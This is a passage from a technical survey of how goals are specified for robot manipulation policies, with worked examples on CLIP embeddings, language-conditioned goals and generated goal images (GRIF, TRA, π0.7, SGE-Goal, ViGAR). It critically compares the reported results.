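4. It adjusts both encoders so that the N matching pairs score higher and the other pairs score lower.

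For image i, step 4 reduces

−log [exp(vᵢ · tᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(vᵢ · tⱼ / τ)],

where τ is a learned number that controls how much small differences in similarity matter. The program does the same for each text, comparing it with all the images.

Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.3 with its own text and 0.2 and 0.1 with two other texts, and τ is 0.1. The three exponentials are about 20.1, 7.4 and 2.7, so the correct text gets 67% of the total. Training raises this share. If all three similarities were 0.2 lower, the share would still be 67%, because it depends only on the differences between them.

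A goal-conditioned policy can take a CLIP vector as its goal input instead of an image. The user then supplies a photograph or a sentence, CLIP's image or text encoder converts it to a vector, and the rest of the policy stays the same.

### Internet pictures, sketches and words as goals

Cui, Niekum and colleagues (2022) used this idea in *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?* without training anything on pairs of goals and robot scenes. Their method, ZeST, embeds the robot's current image and the user's goal with an existing network and measures how similar the two vectors are. The goal can be an image of the robot's own scene, a picture from the internet, a hand-drawn sketch or, with CLIP, a sentence. RT-Sketch, in contrast, needed training on thousands of generated sketches.

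An internet picture of an open microwave shows a different microwave in a different kitchen. ZeST can reduce this problem by comparing changes. The user supplies a starting picture G₀ and a final picture G_f, and the score is the similarity between

ψ(current image) − ψ(robot's first image) and ψ(G_f) − ψ(G₀),

where ψ is the encoder. In a simplified example, a vector has three numbers, for the style of the kitchen, the microwave door and the lighting. The user's pictures go from (5, 0, 2) to (5, 1, 2), a change of (0, 1, 0). The robot's kitchen starts at (1, 0, 4). If the robot opens the door, its vector also changes by (0, 1, 0), and the cosine similarity of the two changes is 1. If it turns up the light instead, the similarity is 0. Comparing the final vectors directly would give 0.60 for the open door and 0.58 for the original scene, which is hardly any difference.

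Cui and colleagues tested ZeST on recordings from a simulated kitchen with five tasks, such as opening the microwave and turning a burner knob. The method had to find frames that satisfied the goal, which an existing goal-image policy could then use as targets. Comparing changes worked better than comparing whole scenes, for both picture and sentence goals. ZeST performed 14 times as well as random guessing, though random guessing is easy to beat when few frames show the right result. Policies trained on recorded data with ZeST's scores as the reward also outperformed policies that only imitated the recordings.

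### Matching a sentence with a change

*Goal representations for instruction following* (He and Myers, 2023) describes GRIF, a method that trains the shared space on robot data and aims to combine the convenience of sentences with the large supply of goal images. He and Myers had 7,000 robot recordings with written instructions and 47,000 without. Any recording can provide a goal image, but only the labelled ones can also provide a sentence.

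GRIF learns to imitate the recorded actions when given a goal image, using all the data, and when given a sentence, using the labelled part. It also uses CLIP-style training on the labelled part to give the sentence and the images similar vectors. The image vector comes from two stacked images, the start and the goal, because instructions usually describe a change. "Put the mushroom in the metal pot" doesn't mention the cloth next to the pot, which looks the same in both images. Myers and He report that the vectors became easier to learn because they could leave out most of the picture.

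This partly settles which property a goal picture stands for. If people label many different recordings "put the mushroom in the metal pot", training pulls all of their image vectors towards the vector for that sentence, so the labels determine which differences between the pictures matter.

The choice of mismatched pairs also affects what the encoder learns. When these pairs were chosen at random, the encoder often matched a sentence to a scene and ignored the task, since recognising the scene, such as a kitchen, was enough to pick the right sentence. GRIF therefore draws up to half of the mismatched pairs from other recordings in the same scene.

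He and Myers tested GRIF on a physical robot with 15 tasks in three scenes. A policy trained only on the labelled recordings completed none of them. A policy trained on both kinds of recording, but without matching the vectors, handled common instructions reasonably well but failed on more complex ones. With a simpler way of matching the vectors, the robot moved better but still struggled with new instructions. GRIF generalised best. GRIF is less suited to instructions about how to do something, such as "pour the water slowly", because it compares only the start and the end of a task.

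### Chaining known steps

Some instructions combine steps that the robot has only practised separately. For example, one recording might show a robot opening a drawer, and another might start with the drawer open and end with a mushroom inside. If no recording shows both steps, a policy that imitates recordings has no example of the whole task to copy.

Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2025) address this in *Temporal Representation Alignment*. Their method, TRA, matches sentences with goal images and also trains the vector of each frame to be similar to the goal vectors of later frames in the same recording. The open-drawer frame then links the goals "drawer open" and "mushroom in drawer", and their goal vectors move closer together. When the policy gets the goal "mushroom in drawer" while the drawer is still closed, it acts much as it would for "drawer open" and opens the drawer.

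They trained TRA on more than 50,000 recordings and tested it with a physical arm on 13 tasks. GRIF was one of the comparison systems, and in this set-up it is identical to TRA without the time training. The table shows success rates on two groups of tasks:

| Tasks | GRIF, sentence | TRA, sentence | GRIF, goal image | TRA, goal image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put two or three food items in one place | 0% | 83% | 0% | 60% |
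| Complete an earlier step before a later one | 0% | 60% | 13% | 43% |

The best of the other systems reached 43% and 33% with sentences, and 47% and 20% with goal images. The results for single tasks are uncertain by around 10 to 20 percentage points, but the gap to GRIF is far larger. On one-step tasks, TRA was not clearly better than the other methods, as one would expect if its benefit comes from linking steps. Some instructions in the first group, such as "put the food items in a container", named a category instead of each item.

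TRA's results in simulation were mixed. It had the highest score in three of the five tests that required joining short recordings. But in a large ant maze with longer recordings, it scored 35% while the best reinforcement learning method scored 83%, and in a task with one cube, it scored 9% to the best method's 99%.

Myers and colleagues also prove a limit on how much error increases with task length, but the limit is loose. For a task twice as long as the recordings, it allows an extra mean squared error of 0.25 when each part of an action lies between 0 and 1. A policy that always chose 0.5 would never exceed that error, so the case for TRA depends on the experiments.

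### One policy with four goal formats

None of these comparisons isolates the goal format, because the systems also differ in their data or training. Hamm's thesis provides a more controlled comparison. A simulated arm works at a table with a drawer, a small green block and a large orange cylinder. The policy receives the camera image as a CLIP vector, and the goal comes in one of four formats:

- the CLIP vector of a goal image
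- the CLIP vector of a sentence such as "block on drawer, drawer closed"
- a list of 9 to 12 ones and zeros, each for one yes-or-no fact about the scene
- a list of 700 ones and zeros that marks the grid cells where the block, the cylinder and the drawer handle should be

The sentence and the list of facts contain the same information. Hamm first trained the policy on goal images, then froze the part that processes the current image and the action, and retrained the part that processes the goal for each of the other formats. The table gives success rates when the policy received one goal for the whole task. It also includes an earlier system that takes an unencoded goal image:

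| Task | Unencoded image | CLIP image | CLIP sentence | List of facts | Grid cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the drawer | 100% | 100% | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Put the block on the drawer unit | 60% | 45% | 38% | 8% | 20% |
| Take the block out, put it on top, close the drawer | 100% | 35% | 35% | 0% | 15% |
| Push the cylinder, then open the drawer | 60% | 95% | 43% | 15% | 10% |
| Close the drawer, then push the cylinder | 60% | 90% | 68% | 72% | 50% |

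Sentences did as well as CLIP images on the third task and worse on the others, most clearly when the arm had to push the cylinder and then open the drawer. The list of facts did better than sentences at closing the drawer, where the goal is a single yes-or-no fact, but much worse when the arm had to place the block precisely. This is partly because the grid cells are too coarse. Each is about 7 cm high, while the block's height has to be correct to within 1 cm.

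This is a master's thesis with five tasks on one simulated table and no physical robot. The success rates come from the best saved version of each policy. Success on a task typically changed by about 15 points from one saved version to the next, so small differences between the reported rates mean little. Freezing part of the policy made the comparison fairer but probably lowered success with sentence goals, since a policy trained on sentences from the start averaged 56% on whole-task goals, compared with 45% for the corresponding frozen version.

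### Why smaller steps helped sentences and hurt pictures

Hamm also divided the tasks into subgoals. A task such as "push the cylinder, then open the drawer" became two subgoals, one for each skill, or four, with each skill split at the moment the object starts to move. The next subgoal appeared as soon as the arm reached the current one. These are the average success rates over all five tasks:

| Goals given | CLIP image | CLIP sentence | List of facts | Grid cells |
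|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for the whole task | 73% | 48% | 35% | 37% |
| One per skill | 54% | 58% | 52% | 50% |
| Two per skill | 52% | 52% | 50% | 34% |

With image goals, the arm reached 74% of the per-skill subgoals when Hamm tested each one separately. If a task needs two steps and they succeed independently, the chance of completing both is 0.74² ≈ 0.55, close to the 54% in the table. Most of the loss therefore comes from having to complete several steps. The exception was the push followed by the drawer, for which success fell from 95% to 15%. Each step was easy by itself, but the first left the arm in a position from which it couldn't complete the second.

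Dividing a task into subgoals also compounds the risk of failure when the goals are sentences, but their results had more room to improve. A sentence describing the final scene led to success only 48% of the time, which suggests that it gave the policy too little guidance. Hamm attributes the improvement from dividing the task to shorter goals being easier to connect with the image. When each skill was tested separately, sentence subgoals succeeded about 82% of the time, slightly more often than image subgoals. The whole-task image goal already worked well, so dividing it mainly added opportunities to fail.

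The length of the description mattered much less. When Hamm kept the subgoals the same and added details such as whether the gripper was touching an object, average success changed by no more than about three points.

At its best single setting, the sentence policy averaged 58%, compared with about 76% for the system with unencoded images. The scoring accounts for some of this difference. In five of nine failed attempts at the push-and-drawer task, the objects ended up matching the description but outside the simulator's strict distance limits. Because a description allows a range of positions, a policy that satisfies it will fail some tests designed for one exact position.

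### The gap between image and text vectors

CLIP is trained to score the correct sentence above the others, but that score does not have to be high. Image vectors and text vectors occupy separate regions of the space, a separation called the modality gap. In Hamm's scenes, a picture and its own description had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. A sentence goal would therefore never reach a fixed threshold that works for two images, such as the 0.8 in the navigation system built on DINOv3.

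The gap also limits how freely a user can replace a picture with a sentence. Hamm took two policies trained only on image goals and gave them text vectors without further training. Success fell from 76% to 25% for one and from 70% to 34% for the other. The policies still got some information from the sentences, but they needed training on text vectors to make better use of them. Turning the sentence into a picture first would avoid the mismatch, but the picture would fill in details that the sentence had left open.

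The simulated scenes made the problem worse, because they don't look like the photographs on the web. When Hamm used a picture to look up its own description, CLIP did no better than chance. More accurate matching doesn't guarantee better control, either. Training the image encoder further on these scenes raised the success rate of a similar search from 1–2% to 14%, but the best policy built on the retrained encoder completed only 42% of tasks, compared with 58% for the original encoder.

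### Word order and spatial relations

The running example depends on a spatial relation, and CLIP represents spatial relations poorly. Hamm cites Winoground, which tests whether a model can match two pictures with two captions that use the same words in a different order. Leading image-text models performed close to chance. In the running example, a model with this weakness would confuse "red left of blue" with "blue left of red", even though no arrangement satisfies both goals.

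Contrastive training explains part of this. If the other captions in a batch are about dogs, bridges and birthday cakes, the encoder can pick the right one from the words "red" and "blue" alone. It has to use word order only if the batch contains a caption with the relation reversed. Research that Hamm cites traces the weakness to this shortcut and finds that adding such captions to the training data helps only partly. GRIF's mismatched pairs from the same scene serve a similar purpose.

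Negation caused a related problem. Hamm tried 324 ways of wording the goals, and the most harmful choice was to include negated facts, such as "the block is not in the drawer". These phrases appeared in almost every goal, which made the vectors for different goals more alike. A sentence's vector may also barely reflect the word "not".

Newer encoders may do better. SigLIP 2, for example, has improved spatial understanding, though it gave worse results than CLIP in Hamm's early tests.

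### Adding two goal vectors

Since sentences and pictures become vectors of the same length, a program can add or average them. Whether the result means "and" depends on how the agent uses the vector. If the score is plain similarity, the similarity of an image v to the sum of two goals a and b is

v · (a + b) = v · a + v · b,

so, as with averaged rewards, a close match with one goal can make up for a poor match with the other. Suppose an image that satisfies only goal A has similarities of 0.36 and 0.22 with the two goals, and an image that satisfies both has 0.28 and 0.28. The sums are 0.58 and 0.56, so the first image wins. Taking the smaller similarity, as the Boolean task algebra does with values, would rank them correctly at 0.22 and 0.28. Averaging the vectors instead of adding them only halves both sums.

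Hamm's policy uses a learned score with a different meaning. Its training method compares states that follow an action with states from other recordings. With perfect training, the score for a goal is the logarithm of the chance of reaching that goal, minus a constant that depends on how common the goal is. Adding two goal vectors inside this scoring network adds the logarithms, which multiplies the chances:

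| Action | Chance of reaching A | Chance of reaching B | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head for A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Head for B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Keep both within reach | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 |

The product favours the third action, so it is closer to "and" than the sums of Touati and Ollivier, which count time spent in either goal. But the product doesn't require A and B to be true at the same moment. For "drawer closed" and "block out of the drawer", an agent could score well by closing the drawer, then opening it again to take out the block.

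This calculation also applies only to vectors inside the scoring network. CLIP's vectors pass through further layers first, so adding two of them before those layers gives a different result, and the policy was never trained on such sums. Neither Hamm nor Myers and colleagues tested such sums, since every combined task in their experiments was given as a single sentence, picture or list, or as a series of subgoals.

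Hamm's list of facts does let the user combine goals exactly, by marking two facts as true. But the policy given "block on the drawer unit" and "drawer closed" this way never completed the task of taking the block out, putting it on top and closing the drawer. When given per-skill subgoals one at a time, the same kind of policy reached about three quarters of them across the five tasks.

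## Drawing the goal from a sentence: generated goal images

A program can turn a sentence into a goal image instead of comparing the sentence with camera images. An image model edits the current camera frame to show the requested result, and a goal-conditioned policy tries to reach that result. The user doesn't have to arrange or photograph a scene, and the policy still gets a detailed goal image.

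Suppose the blue block is in the centre of the three-by-three table, the red block is in the bottom right cell, and the user asks for red to the left of blue. Of the 27 arrangements that fit the sentence, three leave the blue block where it is, with red in one of the three cells of the left column. The image model might draw red in the middle left cell. The policy then aims for exactly that arrangement, because the image shows only one arrangement and not the general property that the sentence expresses.

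Over-specification does less harm in a generated goal image than in a photograph from another day. The model makes the goal image by editing the current frame, so as long as it changes only what the user asked for, everything else in the scene already matches the goal.

Users can also combine goals within the sentence, so the program never has to merge two pictures, but the image model has to understand the sentence. If the user adds "and not in a corner", the middle left cell is the only one of the three that still fits, so the model should draw red there. If the sentence joins two goals with "or", the model can draw either one.

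### How an image model edits a scene

The robot systems described below use diffusion models or a close relative called flow matching. For editing, each training example consists of a picture before a change, a sentence describing the change, and a picture after it. The program mixes the "after" picture with random noise:

mixture = (1 − σ) · x + σ · ε

Here x is one number in the picture, ε is the noise, and σ sets the amount of noise from 0 to 1. The network receives the mixture, the "before" picture and the sentence, and learns to predict ε − x, the direction from the finished picture to the noise.

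If x is 0.2, ε is 1.2 and σ is 0.75, the mixture is 0.95 and the correct prediction is 1. Subtracting a quarter of that prediction gives 0.70, and two more such steps give 0.45 and then 0.20, which is x. To edit a new scene, the program starts from pure noise and removes it in steps like these, guided by the current camera frame and the sentence. In practice, the numbers are usually entries in a latent vector instead of pixels.

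The starting noise is random, so the same sentence can lead to different pictures. Removing the noise gradually lets the model produce one acceptable picture instead of an average of several.

Researchers were generating goals before these editors existed. By 2020, they were producing imagined latent goals from instructions, similar to those RIG practised on. LfVoid (2023) edited the robot's camera image using a text-to-image model with no extra training for the task. It then trained a success classifier on the edited images, much as VICE does with a user's examples. *Goal Images Are Control Targets* reports that LfVoid's images often departed from the original scene.

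SuSIE, also from 2023, started with an image editor that follows written instructions and trained it further on robot video. It generates subgoal images showing the scene a short way into the future, and a policy pursues each one before the next appears. A later system, GHIL-Glue, filters out subgoal images that stray from the task.

### Subgoal images in π0.7

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot model from the company Physical Intelligence that uses subgoal images on a much larger scale. The model is a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and text into movements. It has about five billion parameters and learned from recordings of many robots and tasks.

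The policy receives the overall task, such as "clean the kitchen", and the next step in words, such as "open the fridge door". The words don't specify how the arm should grasp the handle, so the policy can also receive a picture of the near future for each of up to three cameras. The front camera's picture shows where the objects should be, and the wrist cameras' pictures show the position of the grippers.

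A second network, the world model, draws these pictures. Ai and colleagues built it from BAGEL, a model with 14 billion parameters that can interpret, edit and generate images. They continued its training on robot recordings and first-person videos, both divided into steps with written labels. For each frame, the world model learned to draw the last frame of the current step. They also mixed in general image-editing and video data to preserve what BAGEL had learned from the web. Label quality mattered a great deal, especially how accurately the labels marked when each step began and ended.

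The policy learned from subgoals at varying distances. In a quarter of cases, the subgoal was the last frame of the current step; otherwise, it was a random frame from the next four seconds. This is hindsight relabelling with a nearby frame as the goal. Ai and colleagues also trained the policy on many images from the world model, since generated images differ from real ones.

Subgoal images appeared in only 25% of the training examples. Given an image of the near future, the policy only has to infer which movement connects two frames, a task it learned much faster. Because most examples had no subgoal image, the policy can work with or without one.

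While the robot is running, the world model draws new subgoals whenever the step changes, or after four seconds if it doesn't. Drawing them takes 1.25 seconds on four powerful graphics processors, and the robot keeps moving in the meantime. Each new picture starts from the current camera frame, so if the last movement left a cup slightly out of place, the next picture can show the cup where it actually is.

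### Where the pictures helped π0.7

Ai and colleagues ran the same policy with and without subgoal images. The effect depended on the kind of task:

- With unusual instructions, such as "pick up the fruit on the largest plate", the images improved performance further, though the policy without them already did better than the company's earlier models.
- One test asked the robot to move food from the microwave to the fridge, while its recordings of this task only showed food going the other way. The images were critical for success here.
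- The images also helped a large two-armed robot fold towels and shirts, although the company had no recordings of that robot folding laundry.
- For long kitchen tasks that were new to the robot, such as loading an air fryer, a person gave instructions one step at a time. The robot did better when it also received subgoal images.
- For short new tasks, such as spinning a desk fan or wiping headphones, results were about the same with and without images.

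Most of these results appear only in charts, but the shirt-folding test has exact figures. With subgoal images, the robot succeeded in 80% of attempts and completed 85.6% of the task on average. For comparison, ten experienced operators controlled the same robot remotely, though none had folded a shirt with it before. They succeeded in 80.6% of 30 attempts and completed 90.9% of the task on average.

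The world model and the policy receive the same instruction, so the only new information in the picture is what the world model has learned about how the result should look, much of it from web images and videos of people. This would explain why the pictures helped most where the robot's own recordings were missing or misleading. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be certain which tasks were truly new, because related skills may appear elsewhere in such a large collection of recordings.

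### SGE-Goal: first decide where the object will go

An editor can misread the instruction or change parts of the scene that should stay the same. *Goal Images Are Control Targets* presents SGE-Goal, a method for training image editors to make fewer of these mistakes. It separates the question of where an object should go from the work of drawing it there:

1. A program finds the object's name in the instruction. Existing detectors look for matching objects in the camera image, another model checks each candidate, and the program produces a mask of the object's current position. This step needs no training.
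2. A trained image model receives the camera image, the instruction and the first mask. It draws a second mask that marks where the object will be after the move.
3. Another trained image model receives all of these and draws the goal image.

The masks of Shahriar and colleagues show only which object to act on, while SGE-Goal's second mask also specifies a destination. The masks in the training data also include the robot arm, because the arm moves with the object.

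To protect the rest of the scene, training in step 3 adds a penalty for changes outside both masks:

penalty = average of (new pixel − old pixel)² · (1 − m)

The value of m is 1 inside either mask and 0 elsewhere. Suppose a picture is a row of six pixels, and a block moves from the second to the fifth. Both positions are inside a mask, so these changes add nothing to the penalty. If the model also darkens the first pixel by 0.5, the penalty is 0.25 / 6, or about 0.04.

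The researchers extracted the training examples automatically from robot videos. Their program tracked each object, separated those that moved a lot from those that moved little, and used a frame from after the arm had let go as the "after" picture. Fifty people rated a sample of the pictures and masks from 1 to 5, and the lowest average for any component was 4.44.

SGE-Goal splits an instruction into steps and generates a goal image for each one. "Open the drawer and put the apple in it" becomes two steps. The split depends on the scene, since "put the broccoli in the pot" is one step if the pot is open and two if it has a lid. The image generated for each step becomes the starting image for the next, and the user no longer has to supply a picture for every step.

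### Results over chains of steps

The researchers tested nine image generators in CALVIN, a simulated table where a robot arm moves blocks and opens drawers. They kept the policy fixed and changed only the source of the goal images. Two of the generators were FLUX.1 Kontext and FLUX.2 klein, open image editors that had been trained with SGE-Goal. The others included the same two editors without this training and two much larger commercial systems, Gemini 3 Pro Image and GPT Image 1.5.

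The main policy, GR-MG, received the written instruction along with the goal image. The table shows its success rates for chains of one to five steps. The last row shows the results when it received only the instruction:

| Source of the goal image | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Kontext with SGE-Goal | 73.1% | 59.7% | 47.3% | 36.8% | 30.9% |
| FLUX.2 klein with SGE-Goal | 71.8% | 53.8% | 34.8% | 21.4% | 17.3% |
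| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 63.3% | 36.9% | 18.1% | 8.1% | 4.4% |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 60.2% | 36.7% | 17.1% | 6.2% | 3.4% |
| SuSIE | 55.8% | 28.4% | 9.9% | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| FLUX.1 Kontext without SGE-Goal | 50.3% | 28.6% | 12.8% | 4.8% | 2.6% |
| No image | 59.0% | 37.8% | 13.1% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

At five steps, FLUX.1 Kontext with SGE-Goal led to seven times as many successes as Gemini. The generators ranked in almost the same order with a second policy, from GHIL-Glue, although that policy never completed five steps with any of them.

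SGE-Goal's pictures combined with the instruction beat text alone at every chain length, but the results don't support the paper's broader conclusion that visual goals in general beat text. On single steps, GR-MG did worse with pictures from SuSIE or the untrained editor than with no picture, evidently because a bad goal image can mislead the policy. On two steps, even Gemini's pictures gave slightly worse results than the instruction alone.

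### Do errors accumulate?

When each picture in a chain starts from the previous one, a mistake in the first carries over into all the later ones. If an editor removes a block by accident, the block is missing from every later goal. The researchers attribute the steep decline of the other generators to this buildup of unwanted changes.

The table alone doesn't prove this. If each step succeeded independently, Gemini's 63.3% success rate on single steps would give about 10% on five, but the actual rate was 4.4%. The same calculation gives about 7% for the instruction alone, but the actual rate was 0.2%, even though that method used no generated pictures. Some of the decline must have another cause, such as an early step leaving the arm or an object in an awkward position.

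A third policy provides a better test, because the researchers also ran it with real goal images at every chain length. They trained this policy, a version of an existing model called Octo, themselves, and gave it only the goal image in the main tests:

| Source of the goal image | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real goal images | 36.2% | 17.1% | 6.2% |
| FLUX.2 klein with SGE-Goal | 35.6% | 16.7% | 5.4% |
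| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 21.0% | 6.7% | 1.4% |

With Gemini's pictures, the policy was 58% as successful as with real pictures on one step, 39% on two and 23% on three. The widening gap is consistent with drawing errors accumulating. SGE-Goal's pictures remained nearly as useful as real ones, at 98%, 98% and 87%.

π0.7 limits this problem by starting each picture from a fresh camera frame. That requires a fast image model. SGE-Goal takes about 10.6 seconds to produce one picture on a single, less powerful graphics processor, so on that hardware it couldn't draw a new one every four seconds.

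### Accuracy and photorealism

To find out what makes a goal image useful, the researchers built an automatic evaluator that scores 15 aspects of each image. They then measured the rank correlation between each aspect's scores and the policies' success. A rank correlation of 1 means that two rankings agree perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

Choosing the right object had a rank correlation with success of 0.92 for GR-MG and 0.95 for the GHIL-Glue policy. The correlations were 0.90 and 0.88 for showing the right end state, but only 0.25 and 0.07 for photorealism. A general score for editing quality had a correlation of about 0.67, so it was somewhat useful for choosing a generator, but it ranked the best ones in the wrong order.

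The next table shows the share of pictures that passed three of the evaluator's tests on CALVIN. The last column gives GR-MG's average success over all five chain lengths:

| Image generator | Right object | Right end state | Photorealistic | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Kontext with SGE-Goal | 36% | 46% | 43% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 35% | 46% | 69% | 26.2% |
| Clover | 32% | 36% | 1% | 23.1% |
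| Qwen Image Edit | 26% | 40% | 71% | 22.7% |
| FLUX.1 Kontext without SGE-Goal | 13% | 15% | 40% | 19.8% |

GR-MG did about equally well with goal images from Clover, a generator built for robots, and Qwen, a general-purpose image editor, even though almost none of Clover's images looked realistic and Qwen's were the most realistic of all.

The evidence for the other half of the claim is weaker. Gemini's pictures were right about the object and the end state almost exactly as often as SGE-Goal's, but GR-MG's average success was only about half as high with Gemini's pictures. Rank correlation doesn't reflect the size of this gap because it uses only the order of the generators. Accuracy separates the poor generators from the good ones, but something else must explain SGE-Goal's lead over Gemini.

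Unwanted changes to the scene are a possible explanation, since SGE-Goal's training penalises them, but the evaluator's own measures only partly support it. Unrelated colour changes correlated fairly strongly with success, but added objects, which one would expect to mislead a policy badly, showed almost no correlation for GR-MG.

### The advantage of training on the test domain

SGE-Goal's editors trained on CALVIN recordings before the CALVIN tests, but the commercial systems did not. The comparison therefore can't show whether SGE-Goal would still lead if Gemini trained on the same recordings.

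Training without the masks hardly helped FLUX.1 Kontext, raising success on single steps from 50.3% to 50.7%. Adding the first mask raised it to 60.1%, and adding the second raised it to 73.1%. Over five steps, success was 3.5% with only the first mask and 30.9% with the full method. For FLUX.2 klein, training without masks accounted for 8 of the 20 points gained on single steps. Familiarity with CALVIN explains part of the improvement for FLUX.2 klein, but the predicted destination contributed more for both editors.

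SGE-Goal's large lead disappeared on SIMPLER-Bridge, a simulator designed to predict how policies will perform on a physical robot. Gemini's pictures led to success in 12.5% of attempts, compared with 10.4% and 8.3% for the two SGE-Goal editors, 7.3% for SuSIE and 2.1% for each untrained editor. Each generator had only 96 attempts, so Gemini led the better SGE-Goal editor by just two successes, which is too few to show that Gemini is better.

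SGE-Goal was also trained on recordings from this domain, so a lack of suitable data doesn't explain the change. The researchers suggest that Gemini's training on web images helps with realistic textures and objects such as carrots. They haven't yet tested any of the generators on a physical robot.

### Mistakes in reading the instruction

The published failures show that spatial relations are still difficult. When the instruction was to put a fork to the left of a pot, SGE-Goal placed its second mask on the pot itself. In another case, it left a cloth on the right burner of a stove instead of moving it to the left one. These mistakes came from the step that predicts the destination, so a perfectly drawn image would still have shown the wrong result.

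The first step can also mark the wrong object. When a yellow duck was hidden in a box, it marked a yellow pepper instead. In other cases the masks were correct but the drawing was wrong. A cloth appeared in its old and new shapes at once, and a coloured block appeared in a drawer where another block had been.

Before taking a goal photograph, a person puts the fork in the right place. When a program generates the goal image from a sentence, it has to interpret phrases such as "left of", and the policy will pursue the goal shown in the image even if that interpretation is wrong. If the instruction is to put the red object left of the blue one but the image shows the opposite, a better policy makes the wrong result more likely.

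### Keeping the sentence alongside the picture

A system can keep the sentence after drawing the picture. *Rethinking World-Action Model for Compositional and In-Context Robotic Manipulation* (Gong, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents ViGAR, which gives its policy both. The policy is a world-action model, a network that predicts the next few camera frames and the movements that will produce them.

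For each step, ViGAR draws a subgoal image and passes it to the policy with the user's original instruction. Gong and colleagues decided against writing a new instruction for each step because mistakes in those instructions could mislead the policy. The image shows where things should be after the current step, and the original instruction describes the overall task.

The last frames of one step look much like the first frames of the next, so the planner that draws the subgoals might draw one for a step the robot has just finished. During training, the researchers therefore labeled the last part of each step with the next step's subgoal. They also gave extra weight to the area around the grippers, where most of the relevant changes happen.

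ViGAR was trained on 2,500 demonstrations in tidy simulated scenes, then tested on 50 tasks, both in similar scenes and in randomly varied ones. The subgoal images helped mainly in the varied scenes, where ViGAR succeeded 67% of the time and a policy built from the same pretrained model without subgoal images succeeded 22% of the time. In the similar scenes, the rates were 82% and 77%.

How the picture is encoded also affects success. A separate test with real goal images compared an encoder that captures the picture's general meaning with one that preserves fine visual detail. In varied scenes, the success rate was 22% without a picture, 24% with the first encoder and 45% with the second. The policy already had the instruction, so a general summary of the picture added little, and the useful part was the exact layout.

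These comparisons show the value of the picture, because the sentence is present throughout. The Octo policy in the SGE-Goal study provides some evidence that the sentence also helps, even when the picture is a real goal image rather than a generated one. The policy succeeded in 36.2% of single steps with real goal images alone and in 50.1% when the sentence was added.

Adding the instruction also made the choice of image generator almost irrelevant. Across generators, success ranged from 15.6% to 35.6% with pictures alone, but only from 45.3% to 49.3% with both pictures and the instruction. The researchers conclude that the policy made little use of the picture when it had an instruction. Its training may have contributed to this, since each example contained a picture or an instruction but never both. GR-MG, by contrast, was strongly affected by the quality of the picture even though it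 always had the instruction.

A sentence can also specify the kind of action the user wants. For this reason, the small robot system in Lee's *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) takes both a goal image and an instruction. One of its networks selects a skill, and the text is meant to help it distinguish "move the cup" from "throw it away".

### Choosing the steps from a final picture

The user can also give ViGAR a photograph of the final result, and the planner then draws the intermediate steps that lead to it. Gong and colleagues tested this on a physical robot that had to put fruit into two trays or desk items into a box. The instruction and the starting scene stayed the same, and only the photograph showed which items should go where.

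Over 20 attempts in each condition, the robot completed an average of 77.5% of the task when the arrangement followed a pattern from its training and 47.5% when the pattern was new. The second result still shows some ability to combine familiar steps in a new way.

This reduces the work of describing a sequence in pictures, because the user supplies one photograph and the planner chooses an order. If the order matters to the user, the instruction has to specify it.

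### What the drawing leaves out

Suppose a user asks a robot to put a book anywhere on a shelf with six free places. The image model draws the book in one of them, so the goal image excludes the other five. If someone fills the pictured place before the robot gets there, the pictured goal becomes impossible, although the user's request is still easy to satisfy. A system can choose another place if it regularly redraws its goal from the camera image, but not if it follows a chain of pictures drawn in advance, because none of them shows the new obstacle.

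Like a photograph, the picture can make the robot do unnecessary work. If the red block slips into the top left cell on its way to the middle left one, it is already left of the blue block, but the policy will keep pushing. To stop then, the program would have to check the scene against the sentence instead of the picture.

One possible remedy is to generate many pictures from different random noise and let the robot aim for whichever is easiest to reach. This is the earlier method for "or", with a program producing the pictures. It would still cover only the arrangements the model drew, and the robot would accept any wrong drawing among them as a goal.

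Instructions about what happens along the way are harder to draw. If the user says "put the cup on the shelf, but do not touch the glass", the goal image shows the cup on the shelf and the glass in its place. A robot that brushed against the glass without moving it would produce the same picture. Subgoal images every few seconds could show the arm going around the glass, but they don't specify the movement between images. They also can't show that the detour is required, since the arm might have taken that path for another reason.

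The policy can receive this part of the request only as words. π0.7, GR-MG and ViGAR give their policies the instruction as well as the picture, so the prohibition at least reaches the network that controls the arm. Whether the arm avoids the glass depends on whether the policy has learned from recordings what "do not touch" requires.
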